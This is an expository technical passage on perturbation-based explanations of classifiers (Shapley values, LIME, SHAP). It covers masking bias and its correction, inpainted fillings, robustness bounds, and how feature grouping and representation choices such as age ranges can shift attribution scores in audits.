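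### Measuring the bias

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often a classifier predicts each class on masked and unmasked inputs. If p_c is the share of unmasked inputs that get class c, and q_c is the share of masked inputs that do, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The bias is 0 when masking leaves the share of inputs assigned to each class unchanged. If a classifier labels half of all unmasked scans healthy but 90% of masked ones, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

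This measure requires only predicted labels, so anyone with query access can compute it. But it can miss errors that cancel out. If masking changed as many predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumour", the measure would still be 0. It can also count a reasonable response as bias, since a classifier should arguably predict "healthy" more often when the masks cover most of the tumours.

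### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, leaves the classifier alone and adjusts its outputs. Let z be the list of logits for a masked input, one per class. MCal replaces it with

$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. If black patches simply added 2 to the logit for "healthy", for example, b would subtract 2 from it. With four classes, W and b contain only 20 numbers.

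To find these numbers, one queries the classifier on complete inputs and on masked versions of them, then adjusts W and b so that the corrected outputs for the masked versions match the classes predicted for the complete inputs as closely as possible. This requires no true labels. The optimisation problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and the test runs took five seconds or less. Because the bias varies with the amount of masking, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate.

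They tested MCal on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for exam questions, and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, for tables. The masks were black patches, a made-up word and average feature values. The alternatives included a different filling, such as average colours, retraining on masked inputs, and using or adding support for missing features within the model. The table shows the bias under each approach, with lower values better:

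| Dataset | No correction | Different filling | Retraining | Support for missing features | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA exam questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.1700 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA exam questions | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.1520 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
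| PhysioNet patient records | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer records | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart records | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal reduced the bias at least fifteenfold on every dataset and did better than retraining on all but the brain scans. The comparison somewhat favors MCal, because MCal had a separate correction for each masking rate, while retraining produced one model for all rates. With a single correction, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

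The transformer modification that Jain and colleagues recommended barely helped on these medical images, and slightly increased the bias on brain scans. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values roughly doubled or tripled the bias on two datasets, probably because a model trained on complete records never learns how to handle missing values.

Sridhar and colleagues also used the brain scans to test whether the correction improves the explanations. They kept only the patches that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and measured how far the predicted class's output fell. It fell less after the correction, which they take as a sign of more accurate rankings. The test isn't conclusive, because they trained the correction to preserve predictions under masking, so the output might fall less whichever patches they kept.

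The corrected scores also describe the classifier together with its correction, rather than the classifier alone. MCal estimates which class the classifier would have predicted for the complete input, much as a surrogate trained on masked inputs does. Unlike a surrogate, though, MCal uses only the classifier's outputs and has no access to the visible features. If a masked scan with a visible tumour and a masked healthy scan produce the same logits, no correction can separate them.

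MCal works with query access as long as the classifier returns a score for every class, not just a label. Sridhar and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which is available only through queries, using selected exam questions. In one about choosing a drug, the correction raised the scores of "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and "pain" and lowered that of "suprapubic", which only describes a location. This seems medically sensible, but no doctors assessed the explanations. Classifiers with many classes are harder to correct. With 1,000 classes, W and b contain about a million numbers, so Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler version that rescales each class separately and needs only 2,000.

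A classifier can also keep the right label but return the wrong probability. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) shows that models systematically give unreliable probabilities for the kinds of altered inputs that explainers use. This matters for Shapley values because they usually depend on the size of each output, not just the label.

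### Testing whether a mask removes what it covers

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, argue that whether a masked image looks natural is the wrong test. They look instead at the interactions between features, which they define as

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

The interaction among the features in S is the part of v(S) that smaller subsets of S don't account for. For example, a bird's forehead, eyes and beak might together raise the output by more than they do separately or in pairs. Masking the forehead should remove every interaction that involves it and create no new ones. Blurring can fail because it leaves part of the forehead's effect in place. Blacking out all three parts can fail because the network responds to the resulting black shape.

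Ren and colleagues added up the absolute sizes of the interactions in masked images, subtracted the total for pure noise, and divided by the total for the original image. A ratio near 0 means that masking removed most interactions and created few. They used 20 images from each of two datasets and masked squares of an 8 × 8 grid:

| Filling | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
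| Zeros | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average values | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Replacing masked features with zeros left more interaction in the digits than there was before masking. Replacing them with average values worked best among the existing methods on digits but worst on photographs, so a replacement that works for one classifier may fail for another.

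The learned baseline is a set of fixed values that Ren and colleagues optimise to keep interactions between small groups of features as weak as possible. They reason that a wrong baseline splits one interaction into several. Suppose f = (x − 2)(y − 3) and the instance is (3, 4), where the output is 1. With the baseline (2, 3), f has only an interaction between x and y, and each feature scores 0.5. With the baseline (1, 1), f also has a constant term and separate effects for x and y, and the scores become −1 and 0.

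Ren and colleagues call the second pair of scores incorrect, which is true only if the right baseline is the one that gives the simplest explanation. The scores of −1 and 0 correctly compare the instance with (1, 1), whose output is 2, and someone could have a good reason to want that comparison. The same assumption affects their accuracy test on artificial functions, because they used the simplest explanation to define the right scores. In that test, 100% of the scores were right with the learned baseline, compared with between 34% and 83% with five other settings. Their optimisation also uses the network's gradients, so someone with only query access can't run it.

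### Filling images with generated content

An inpainting model fills a hole in an image with content that fits the surroundings. It needs no access to the classifier, so it suits black-box explanations. Agarwal and Nguyen tested an inpainter called DeepFill by removing the birds from 1,000 photographs and asking a classifier to identify the species:

| What replaced the bird | Correct labels |
|---|---|
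| Nothing (original image) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting hid the birds better than blur or grey did. Noise hid them even better, but it produces an unnatural image, so low classifier accuracy alone does not show that a filling is suitable.

Using DeepFill in LIME improved the explanations modestly. The share of images in which the explanation failed to locate the object fell from 28.1% to 26.6%. In a second test, which blacks out the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks the class's probability, the average probability fell from 0.136 to 0.117, where lower is better. Neither test is ideal, because the first assumes that the classifier relies on the object, and the second evaluates explanations with the same kind of masked images that inpainting is meant to avoid.

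In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) introduced LILI, a version of LIME that uses LaMa, a newer inpainter, instead of DeepFill. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the high-level features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images. Lower values mean the sets are more similar. They compared 10,000 real photographs with five masked versions of each.

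| Method | Filling | Distance from real images | Agreement between repeated runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | average colour of each patch | 30.5 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | DeepFill | 56.5 | 0.723 | 8.7 |
| LILI | LaMa | 6.7 | 0.852 | 12.1 |

By this measure, DeepFill's images were less realistic than plain patches of average colour. LILI also had the best average score on a test of whether the classifier could still recognise the class from a small crop around the highest-ranked region, though the test used only 100 images.

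Agarwal and Nguyen found that DeepFill made LIME's explanations more consistent across random samples, while Lindl and colleagues found that it made them less consistent. Their set-ups also differed. In their 2019 comparison, Agarwal and Nguyen used 500 masked images per explanation and covered masked regions with grey patches for ordinary LIME. In 2026, Lindl and colleagues used LIME's default settings, which are normally 1,000 images and average colours.

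### When the inpainter restores the evidence

Better inpainters can restore the feature that a mask is meant to remove. In one of Lindl and colleagues' photographs, the mask covers three rose hips but leaves a few coloured pixels around their edges, and LaMa uses these to paint the rose hips back in. The image looks natural, but the mask has removed almost nothing, so the rose hips would get little credit for the classifier's prediction.

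Expanding the mask by eight pixels hid the edges, and LaMa filled the area with background. But an expanded mask also covers parts of neighbouring patches that should count as present. An expansion of three pixels gave the best average score on the crop test.

Restoring the rose hips is correct under the conditional fill-in rule, because the coloured edges make rose hips likely, just as owning a home makes a high income likely in the loan example. But someone who wants to know how the classifier responds when the rose hips are gone can't find out from an image that restores them.

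Inpainters can also introduce new evidence. When Agarwal and Nguyen masked the backgrounds of 50 bird photographs, DeepFill painted feathers and beaks into them. This is wrong under either view, since real backgrounds don't contain stray beaks. Agarwal and Nguyen avoided the problem in one of their methods by masking only the object. Shapley values can't be computed this way, because they also require coalitions in which the object is present and the background is absent.

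Surrogates avoid sending masked inputs to f altogether, as do methods that use only predictions someone has already observed.

### How far scores can move when the input or model changes

If an input changes slightly, its explanation should arguably change only slightly too. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how much it can change. They assume that the difference between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between the inputs, which holds for most neural networks but not for classifiers with sudden jumps, such as decision trees. For Shapley values with a fixed baseline or marginal fill-in,

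$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\|\le 2\sqrt{n}\,L\,\|x-x'\|$$

where φ(f, x) is the list of all n scores. The factor 2√n has a simple origin. If no coalition's value changes by more than ε, no difference between two coalition values changes by more than 2ε. A score is an average of such differences, so it can't change by more than 2ε either, and the distance between two lists of n scores is at most 2ε√n.

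For conditional fill-in, the limit is L + 2BM instead of L. B is the largest possible size of an output, which is 1 for probabilities, and M limits how quickly the distribution of the absent features changes as the present ones change. M is 0 when the features are independent. For two normally distributed features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, a small change in one can greatly alter the distribution of the other, and Lin and colleagues' formula gives an M of about 1.5. If L is 1, the limit is then about four times as high as for the marginal rule.

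The conditional rule has the advantage when the model changes instead. For two classifiers f and f′,

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\|\le 2\sqrt{n}\,\max|f-f'|$$

If two classifiers have 16 features and their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, their lists of Shapley scores are at most 0.08 apart. Under the conditional rule, the 0.01 limit only has to hold for inputs that can occur, but under the baseline and marginal rules it has to hold for all inputs, including ones that cannot occur.

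Frye and colleagues pointed out that if two classifiers agree on every realistic input, they get the same conditional scores but can get different marginal ones.

Lin and colleagues also cover cases in between. If two classifiers differ by at most ε on realistic inputs, and a share Q of the filled-in inputs is realistic, then the two values of v(S) differ by at most

$$\epsilon Q+2B(1-Q)$$

With ε = 0.01 and Q = 0.4, the bound is about 1.2. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. An audit based on such scores can therefore be misleading about how a classifier treats real cases.

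In Lin and colleagues' experiments, neural networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to reduce L, had more stable Shapley explanations under all three fill-in rules. They acknowledge that their limits are often much higher than the actual changes, because the limits are calculated for the worst case everywhere. Stable scores can still be wrong. If a classifier labels every heavily masked photograph a crossword, similar photographs will get similar explanations, all distorted in the same way.

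## Why masking ties explanations to the classifier's own inputs

A perfect inpainter would get rid of unrealistic inputs, but masking would still limit what an explanation can express. If a classifier rates a face as attractive because the person is smiling, masking can produce a score for the area around the mouth but not for the smile. Perotti, Bajardi and colleagues (2022) write in *Explaining Identity-aware Graph Classifiers through the Language of Motifs* that measuring the effect of removing features "forces the explanation language to match the classifier's feature space".

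### From query access to a limited vocabulary

The argument has four steps:

1. Someone with black-box access can learn about f only by evaluating it.
2. f accepts only complete inputs in its own format, such as a full grid of pixels or a row with a value in every column.
3. A masking game takes each v(S) from f's outputs on inputs that stand for the coalition S.
4. Every coalition therefore needs such an input, so it must be possible to show each player as present or absent in an input that f accepts, whatever the other players are doing.

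The simplest approach is to make each input feature a player. *The Query Channel* (2026) defines masking this way, so the explanation has one score per input coordinate. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) lets each mask entry control a group of input variables, such as a super-pixel. A mask with a dozen entries can then cover all 65,536 input features of a 256-by-256-pixel image.

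A masking explanation can score only input features, groups of them, or terms that have a decoder, a function that turns a description into an input. A smile, for example, is neither a pixel nor a group of pixels, so treating it as a player requires a decoder that can turn a description such as "the same face, not smiling" into an image.

Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022) argue for a stricter requirement in *Latent SHAP*, that LIME and SHAP need a fully invertible function between the classifier's inputs and the terms of the explanation. Abstract terms rarely have such a function, because many inputs share the same description. But an explainer only has to produce a suitable photograph for the word "smiling", or several over which it can average the classifier's outputs. It doesn't have to recover one particular photograph.

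Some classifiers handle incomplete inputs more easily. Perotti and colleagues explain classifiers that accept any graph on a fixed set of nodes, such as a network of connections between brain regions, so they can delete connections without putting anything in their place. The players in their Shapley game are motifs, which are connected patterns of edges between particular nodes. Motifs are easier to interpret than single edges, but they are still groups of input features. If two motifs share an edge, deleting one removes part of the other, so no graph can contain all of the second motif but none of the first motif's edges.

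Shapley values can be computed even when the masked inputs are unrealistic. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) points out that removing a feature from a malware classifier's input may leave a description that matches no real executable file.

Masking, rather than the Shapley formula, ties explanations to the classifier's own inputs. The formula needs only a value for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of players, and those values can come from any source. The employees in the company example were players even though nobody masked them. Cohort Shapley also avoids artificial inputs, because it sets v(S) to the average prediction for records that resemble the instance on the features in S.

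### What pixels and columns can't express

Bitton and colleagues used a classifier that predicts whether someone labelled a celebrity's photograph as attractive. They found SHAP's pixel scores uninformative and wanted scores for characteristics such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". Masking works reasonably well for earrings, since they occupy a few pixels and a face without them is still a face. Testing the effect of smiling requires the same mouth in a different shape, but masking the mouth either leaves a blank patch or, with an inpainter, produces a different mouth that may also be smiling.

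Masking pixels also cannot separate shape from size. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues, 2020) uses images of white figures on a black background. Every white pixel contributes to both a figure's shape and its size, so hiding one changes both. The paper's test classifier counts the white pixels in the top half of the image, so it depends mostly on the figure's size and vertical position, but pixel scores cannot show this.

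Larger regions have the same problem. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) object in *LIMEcraft* that super-pixel explanations show where the important part of an image is, but not whether its colour, shape or position matters. They built a tool that lets users edit a region and query the classifier again. For one photograph of a skin lesion, the classifier's top prediction was a common type of mole, with probability 54.79%. After they changed the lesion's colour, the classifier predicted a benign keratosis with probability 99.80%. A high score for the lesion's super-pixels wouldn't have revealed this sensitivity to colour. Editing the colour does, because it produces an image of the same lesion in a different colour, which the classifier can take as input.

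A relation between features is harder to score. Let D be 1 if the loan applicant's income (A) and home ownership (B) have different values, and 0 if they match. A game with A, B and D as players needs a value for the coalition {A, B}, where A and B are present and D is absent. But A and B determine D, so no input can include both and leave D unknown. The same problem arises with "income exceeds debt" if income and debt are also players. Hryniewska and colleagues mention one response, LIME-Aleph. It adds logic rules to LIME because LIME's scores don't show whether a prediction depends on certain parts of an image or on how those parts relate to each other.

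Masking also can't measure the role of a variable the classifier never receives. Suppose a lender's classifier has no column for sex. If an explainer adds sex as a player and uses the marginal rule, sex always scores 0, because changing it leaves every query to the classifier the same. That score is correct for the classifier's inputs, but it doesn't show whether women get fewer approvals. Checking that requires records of each applicant's sex and the classifier's output.

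### Grouping features into larger players

Grouping features reduces the number of coalitions and can produce players that make more sense to readers. It also changes the game. In the spam example, "prize" scored 0.195, "urgent" 0.250 and "click" 0.445. Suppose an explainer treats "urgent" and "click" as one player because they appear in the same phrase. The coalition values come from the same queries as before:

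| Words present | Probability of spam |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| prize | 0.20 |
| urgent, click | 0.90 |
| all three | 0.99 |

"Prize" now scores 0.095 and the phrase 0.795, compared with a combined 0.695 when the phrase's two words were scored separately. The score for "prize" has halved, although the word itself hasn't changed. Much of its earlier score came from adding it to "urgent" alone or "click" alone, and those coalitions don't exist in the new game.

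In *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, Sokol and Flach (2024) study the groupings that LIME and similar explainers use. They point out that the choice of grouping determines what question an explanation answers, and that developers often reuse a default without checking whether it suits the problem. How well the defaults work depends on the type of data.

Text is the easiest case. A player can be a word, a word stem or a set of words that aren't next to each other, and many text classifiers accept a message with words missing. For images, much depends on the colour that covers the super-pixels. Sokol and Flach tested this on a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 84%. They divided it into 11 super-pixels and covered all but one:

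| Colour of the covered super-pixels | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| Each one's own average colour | 78% |
| A different random colour for each | 56% |
| Black | 15% |

Filling super-pixels with their average colours left most of the dog's outline visible, so the classifier lost very little information. In a larger test on photographs divided into 5 to 40 super-pixels, average colours hid information less effectively than any other option, and the gap grew as the super-pixels got smaller. A small patch of a photograph is often close to a single colour, so replacing it with its average barely changes it. Explanations that use this filling can therefore become less reliable as they get more detailed.

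Masking with black also causes problems, even when the feature groups are medically meaningful. *LCE* (2024) calculates Shapley values for regions of ultrasound images that are meant to correspond to concepts such as a lesion. The classifier it explains gives an all-black image a 96% probability of being benign, partly because benign tumours look like the black blocks. Masking a benign tumour with black therefore replaces one piece of evidence for "benign" with another.

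Super-pixels may also not match the objects a reader has in mind. Automatic methods divide an image by colour and position, so one super-pixel can contain parts of several objects, especially when some are partly hidden. Hryniewska and colleagues let users outline the objects themselves. This makes clearer what a score refers to, but the players are still regions of the image.

For tables, LIME divides numbers into ranges by default. Sokol and Flach give the example of a food's sugar content. If the instance contains 70 g per 100 g and its range is 40–80 g, the player is "between 40 and 80 g". When this player is absent, the value can be anything outside the range, so 0 g and 100 g count as the same. The explainer has to pick a range at random and then a value within it.

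When an explainer masks a feature by replacing its value, the feature's score can depend on how the explainer samples the replacements. Suppose a classifier outputs 1, for unhealthy, for every food with at least 40 g of sugar, and the food being explained meets that threshold. The output is always 1 when the food's own sugar value is kept. If half the replacement values are below 40 g, the average output with sugar masked is 0.5, so sugar's score is 0.5. If 90% of them are below 40 g, the score is 0.9, even though the classifier and the food are the same.

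In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, an earlier version of their work, Sokol and Flach (2020) warn that someone could manipulate LIME's explanations this way. They recommend placing the boundaries between ranges where the classifier's output changes, for example with a decision tree. In the sugar example, a single boundary at 40 g would solve the problem because every food outside the instance's range would then be healthy.

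### Equivalent descriptions with different scores

Ranges and super-pixels lose information, but scores depend on the explanation language even when nothing is lost. Take the lender whose classifier approves exactly when A = 1, and describe its applicants by B and D instead of A and B. Anyone can recover A from the new description, because A equals B when D = 0 and has the opposite value when D = 1. The ten records become:

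| Applicants | B (owns a home) | D (A and B differ) | A, recovered | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (approve) |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |

One in five homeowners has D = 1, and so does one in five of the others, so B and D are independent. The marginal and conditional rules therefore give the same scores. Every combination of B and D also occurs in the records, so the explainer never has to query an unrealistic case. The applicant with a high income and a home has B = 1 and D = 0:

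| Coalition | Inputs to query | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | the ten records as they are | 0.5 |
| {B} | B = 1, with D from each record; A = 1 in eight of ten | 0.8 |
| {D} | D = 0, with B from each record; A = 1 in five of ten | 0.5 |
| {B, D} | B = 1, D = 0, so A = 1 | 1 |

Home ownership (B) adds 0.3 when it joins first and 0.5 when it joins second, so its score is the average, 0.4. D adds nothing when it joins first and 0.2 when it joins second, so it scores 0.1. Home ownership now gets most of the credit, although the classifier doesn't use it. With A and B as players, it scored 0 under the marginal rule and 0.15 under the conditional rule.

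The B column contains the same values in both games, but what stays fixed when B changes is different. With A as the other player, an explainer can change home ownership and leave income alone. With D as the other player, changing B while D stays at 0 also changes income, because D = 0 means that home ownership and income match. Similarly, in calculus, the slope of f(x, y) = x with respect to y is 0 when x stays fixed, but 1 when x − y stays fixed.

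A third description uses A and D, which are also independent and score 0.5 and 0. All three pairs contain the same information about every applicant. As with the four spam games, Shapley's axioms don't determine which pair to use.

This matters for audits. Suppose another lender approves exactly the applicants who own homes. If it describes applicants by income (A) and D, the same calculation gives income a score of 0.4 and D a score of 0.1. The explanation contains no score for home ownership, the only thing that determines the decision.

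### Age ranges and racial categories

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary data preparation can also change scores. In one example, four loan applicants are aged 30, 40, 50 and 40, and the classifier refuses only the 30-year-old, Ann. If its rule is to refuse everyone under 35, Ann's age scores −0.75, because the average output is 0.75 and hers is 0.

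Now suppose the explainer records only whether each applicant is under 50, and queries the classifier with a typical age for each group (40 or 50). All four applicants get a 1, so Ann's age scores 0. This removes the evidence of age discrimination, but the scores now explain why the classifier would approve a 40-year-old, not why it refused Ann.

Hwang and colleagues check for this problem by measuring fidelity, the share of cases in which the scores still add up to the original decision. They trained boosted decision trees on 2018 census data from Virginia to predict who earned more than $50,000 and, separately, who had public health insurance.

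In one set of experiments, ages were grouped into ranges and the classifier was retrained. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the feature ranking. Where it had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. These results combine the effect of describing age differently with the effect of retraining the classifier.

A second set of experiments kept the classifier fixed and changed only the inputs used for the explanation. For one person, dividing ages into 12 equal-width ranges moved age from first to fifth in the importance ranking. Hwang and colleagues then used an optimiser to find boundaries that made age look as unimportant as possible while keeping fidelity at least as high as with equal-width ranges. These boundaries usually pushed age further down the ranking, with fidelity of at least 88%. Merging the Black and White categories brought the importance of race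 close to zero on the insurance task, with 98% fidelity.

High fidelity is weak reassurance here because it tests only the total of the scores, and two explanations can add up to the same decision but divide the credit completely differently. Hwang and colleagues imagine an audit in which the company supplies data it has already processed, so an auditor might not know that other ranges or categories were possible. They recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model.

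### SHAP and LIME with the same age ranges

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested whether LIME is as sensitive as SHAP. Patel trained a random forest on 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and left it unchanged throughout the main experiment. Patel then replaced each age with the midpoint of its range, using 3, 5 or 10 ranges that had either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people, and used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the same 120 predictions each time.

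Patel compared the change in the score for age with the random variation between reruns on the same input. In the table, a ratio above 1 means using ranges changed the score more than a rerun typically does. A "large" change is bigger than 95% of the changes between reruns.

| Age ranges | SHAP: change relative to reruns | LIME: change relative to reruns | Predictions that switched class | Large SHAP change, same class |
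|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 45% |

SHAP's scores changed by more than their random variation between reruns in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in only two. The forest's overall accuracy barely changed, so checking accuracy wouldn't have revealed the effect on explanations. But SHAP's highest ratios of change to random variation are partly due to how little its scores vary between reruns. Even with three equal-width ranges, the median change in age's score was only about two percentage points of probability.

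The feature rankings hardly changed. The median rank correlation between the original and new explanations was at least 0.979 in every condition, and the top three features were typically the same. A reader who looks only at the top few features would probably notice no difference, but could reach a different conclusion about how much age matters by comparing the sizes of the scores.

Hwang and colleagues found larger shifts, of up to 20 places, but the studies measured different things. Patel's explanations had only 12 features, so a shift of 20 places was impossible. Hwang and colleagues gave each category of a categorical feature its own column, which creates many more places. Their figure of 20 is also an extreme case with a retrained classifier, whereas Patel reports medians for a fixed one.

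Patel also shows that SHAP's response has a simple explanation. Let q be the function that replaces an age with the midpoint of its range, and R the background rows. Then, for the same sample of coalitions,

$$\mathrm{KernelSHAP}(f\circ q,\;x,\;R)=\mathrm{KernelSHAP}(f,\;q(x),\;q(R))$$

Explaining a classifier that rounds ages before using them gives the same Shapley values as explaining the original classifier for a person with a rounded age, compared with background rows whose ages are also rounded. The values match because combining features from two rows and then rounding the age gives the same result as rounding both ages first. If rounding changes the Shapley values, the new values may therefore be correct for the original classifier when applied to people with slightly different ages.

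The equation doesn't hold for LIME, which fits a straight line to the original ages while the classifier receives rounded ones. LIME may respond less because it is more robust, because the line smooths over the jumps between ranges, or because LIME's greater randomness hides a real effect. Patel's experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, and it covers only one feature, one dataset and one type of classifier.

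### The case for the classifier's own inputs

If scores depend on the language, there is a case for always using the classifier's own, because this can make different models' scores comparable. They are comparable only if the models use the same columns and the explainer uses the same settings. De Mijolla and colleagues propose other languages, but still count it as a strength of model-agnostic methods that these methods "fix a common language for explanations across different model types". Štrumbelj and Kononenko made a similar point about hospitals and banks that replace their models.

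Explanations in terms of inputs are also easier to check. Anyone with query access can change the income column and see how the output changes. A score for smiling depends on both the classifier and the method used to edit the smiles. If the editing also makes people look younger, the score may include some of the effect of age. de Mijolla and colleagues had a similar problem with handwritten digits, where their representation partly mixed stroke thickness with hole size.

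In the loan example, home ownership scored 0 under the marginal rule with the original columns and 0.4 with the recoded ones. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier uses a particular column should therefore keep the original columns.

But a classifier's own inputs aren't always clear. In Patel's experiment, the explainers worked with 12 features, which software inside the system converted into 106 columns for the forest. Either set could count as the inputs. Similarly, a lender's software might convert A and B into B and D before passing them to the model. An auditor who submits applications in the original form would give home ownership a marginal score of 0, while one who queries the model directly would give it 0.4. A common language therefore requires agreement on where the classifier begins, as well as on columns, ranges and categories. Even then, it can't be used to compare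 a classifier that takes X-rays with one that takes patient records.

Scoring the classifier's own inputs also leaves the reader to interpret the scores. An accurate score for each of an image's 65,536 pixels doesn't show whether a smile affected the prediction. A reader who sees a highlighted mouth may assume the smile did, but masking more pixels won't show whether they're right.

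## Explaining in other terms with a way back to the input

De Mijolla and colleagues propose a framework in which a vocabulary map z(x) converts an image into a description with terms such as "smiling" and "wearing glasses", and a decoder x̃(z) converts such a description back into an image. These terms are the players in the Shapley calculation.

To calculate v(S), the explainer takes these steps:

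1. Describe the instance x as z(x).
2. Draw another input x′ from the data and describe it as z(x′).
3. Combine the two descriptions, taking the terms in S from x and all the others from x′.
4. Decode the result into an input and query f on it.
5. Repeat with other draws of x′ and average the outputs.

As a formula,

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[f\Bigl(\tilde x\bigl(z_S(x),\,z_{\bar S}(x')\bigr)\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

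Suppose the terms are smiling, glasses and hair colour, and the instance is a smiling, dark-haired person without glasses. For the coalition {smiling}, the explainer might draw a photograph of an unsmiling blond person with glasses. The combined description is "smiling, glasses, blond". The decoder edits the original photograph to match, and the classifier returns 0.7. If three more draws give 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, then v({smiling}) is the average of the four outputs, 0.6.

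The recoded loan example followed the same steps with a decoder that recovered income exactly, but most decoders are less accurate. The value of the full coalition is f(x̃(z(x))), the classifier's output for a decoded copy of the instance. If the classifier returns 0.9 for the original photograph and 0.6 for the copy, the scores explain the 0.6. Anyone who can query the classifier can check for such a difference by comparing the two outputs.

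The formula applies the marginal fill-in rule to descriptions. When the terms are independent, the marginal and conditional rules agree, and combining two descriptions gives a plausible third one. This is a reason to look for vocabularies with independent terms.

### Frequencies instead of pixels

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. The lowest frequency is uniform brightness, and the highest completes one oscillation every two pixels. The inverse transform recovers the image exactly. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail. Pixel scores can't separate the two because every pixel contributes to both.

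De Mijolla and colleagues compared two classifiers of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to ignore tiny changes designed to fool it. For one photograph of a horse, the ordinary classifier's Shapley scores extended into the high frequencies, while the adversarially trained classifier's scores were entirely on low ones. Averages over the dataset showed the same difference. A change too small for people to notice made the ordinary classifier label the horse a ship, and the scores attributed this mistake to high frequencies.

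The method also worked on larger photographs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 wave patterns, but grouping them into 25 frequency bands reduced the number of players to 25. Another test used a network trained to recognise 47 kinds of texture. For images of banded and woven surfaces, the scores peaked clearly at the frequencies of the repeating patterns, whereas a map of important pixels didn't show whether colour, shape or texture mattered.

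An exact decoder can still produce unnatural inputs. Combining the broad shapes of one photograph with the fine detail of another gives an image that no camera would produce. The ordinary classifier's sensitivity to high frequencies could partly be a reaction to these mixtures. De Mijolla and colleagues cite a study that hid frequencies differently and reached broadly the same conclusion, but hiding frequencies also creates unusual images.

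### Learned factors and labelled attributes

Frequencies suit questions about texture but not about higher-level terms such as smiles. One option for those is a disentangled representation, in which a neural network learns to describe each image with a few numbers that ideally vary independently. A second network turns the numbers back into an image. The networks can learn these terms without labels, but people then have to name each term by changing its number and seeing how the decoded image changes.

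De Mijolla and colleagues tested this on the white figures from their pixel-counting example, where only the top half of the image matters. On average, vertical position and size got most of the credit, and shape, orientation and horizontal position got little. For one large figure with no pixels in the top half, vertical position accounted for most of the prediction, and size got negative credit because large figures usually reach further up. They had to rotate the learned position terms manually to line them up with the horizontal and vertical axes.

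Another classifier detected whether a handwritten digit contained a hole. The digit's identity got the most credit, as expected, since 0, 6, 8 and 9 almost always have holes and 1, 3, 5 and 7 almost never do. Writing style and stroke thickness also mattered, because some people close the top of a 4 and a thick stroke can fill a hole.

But the learned terms were partly entangled. Besides the overlap between stroke thickness and hole size, the writing-style term mixed 7s with 9s. Changing the style could therefore turn a digit without a hole into one with a hole, and an effect of the digit's identity would be attributed to style. De Mijolla and colleagues expect only a small distortion here, but conclude that explanations are "only as good as the chosen semantic representation".

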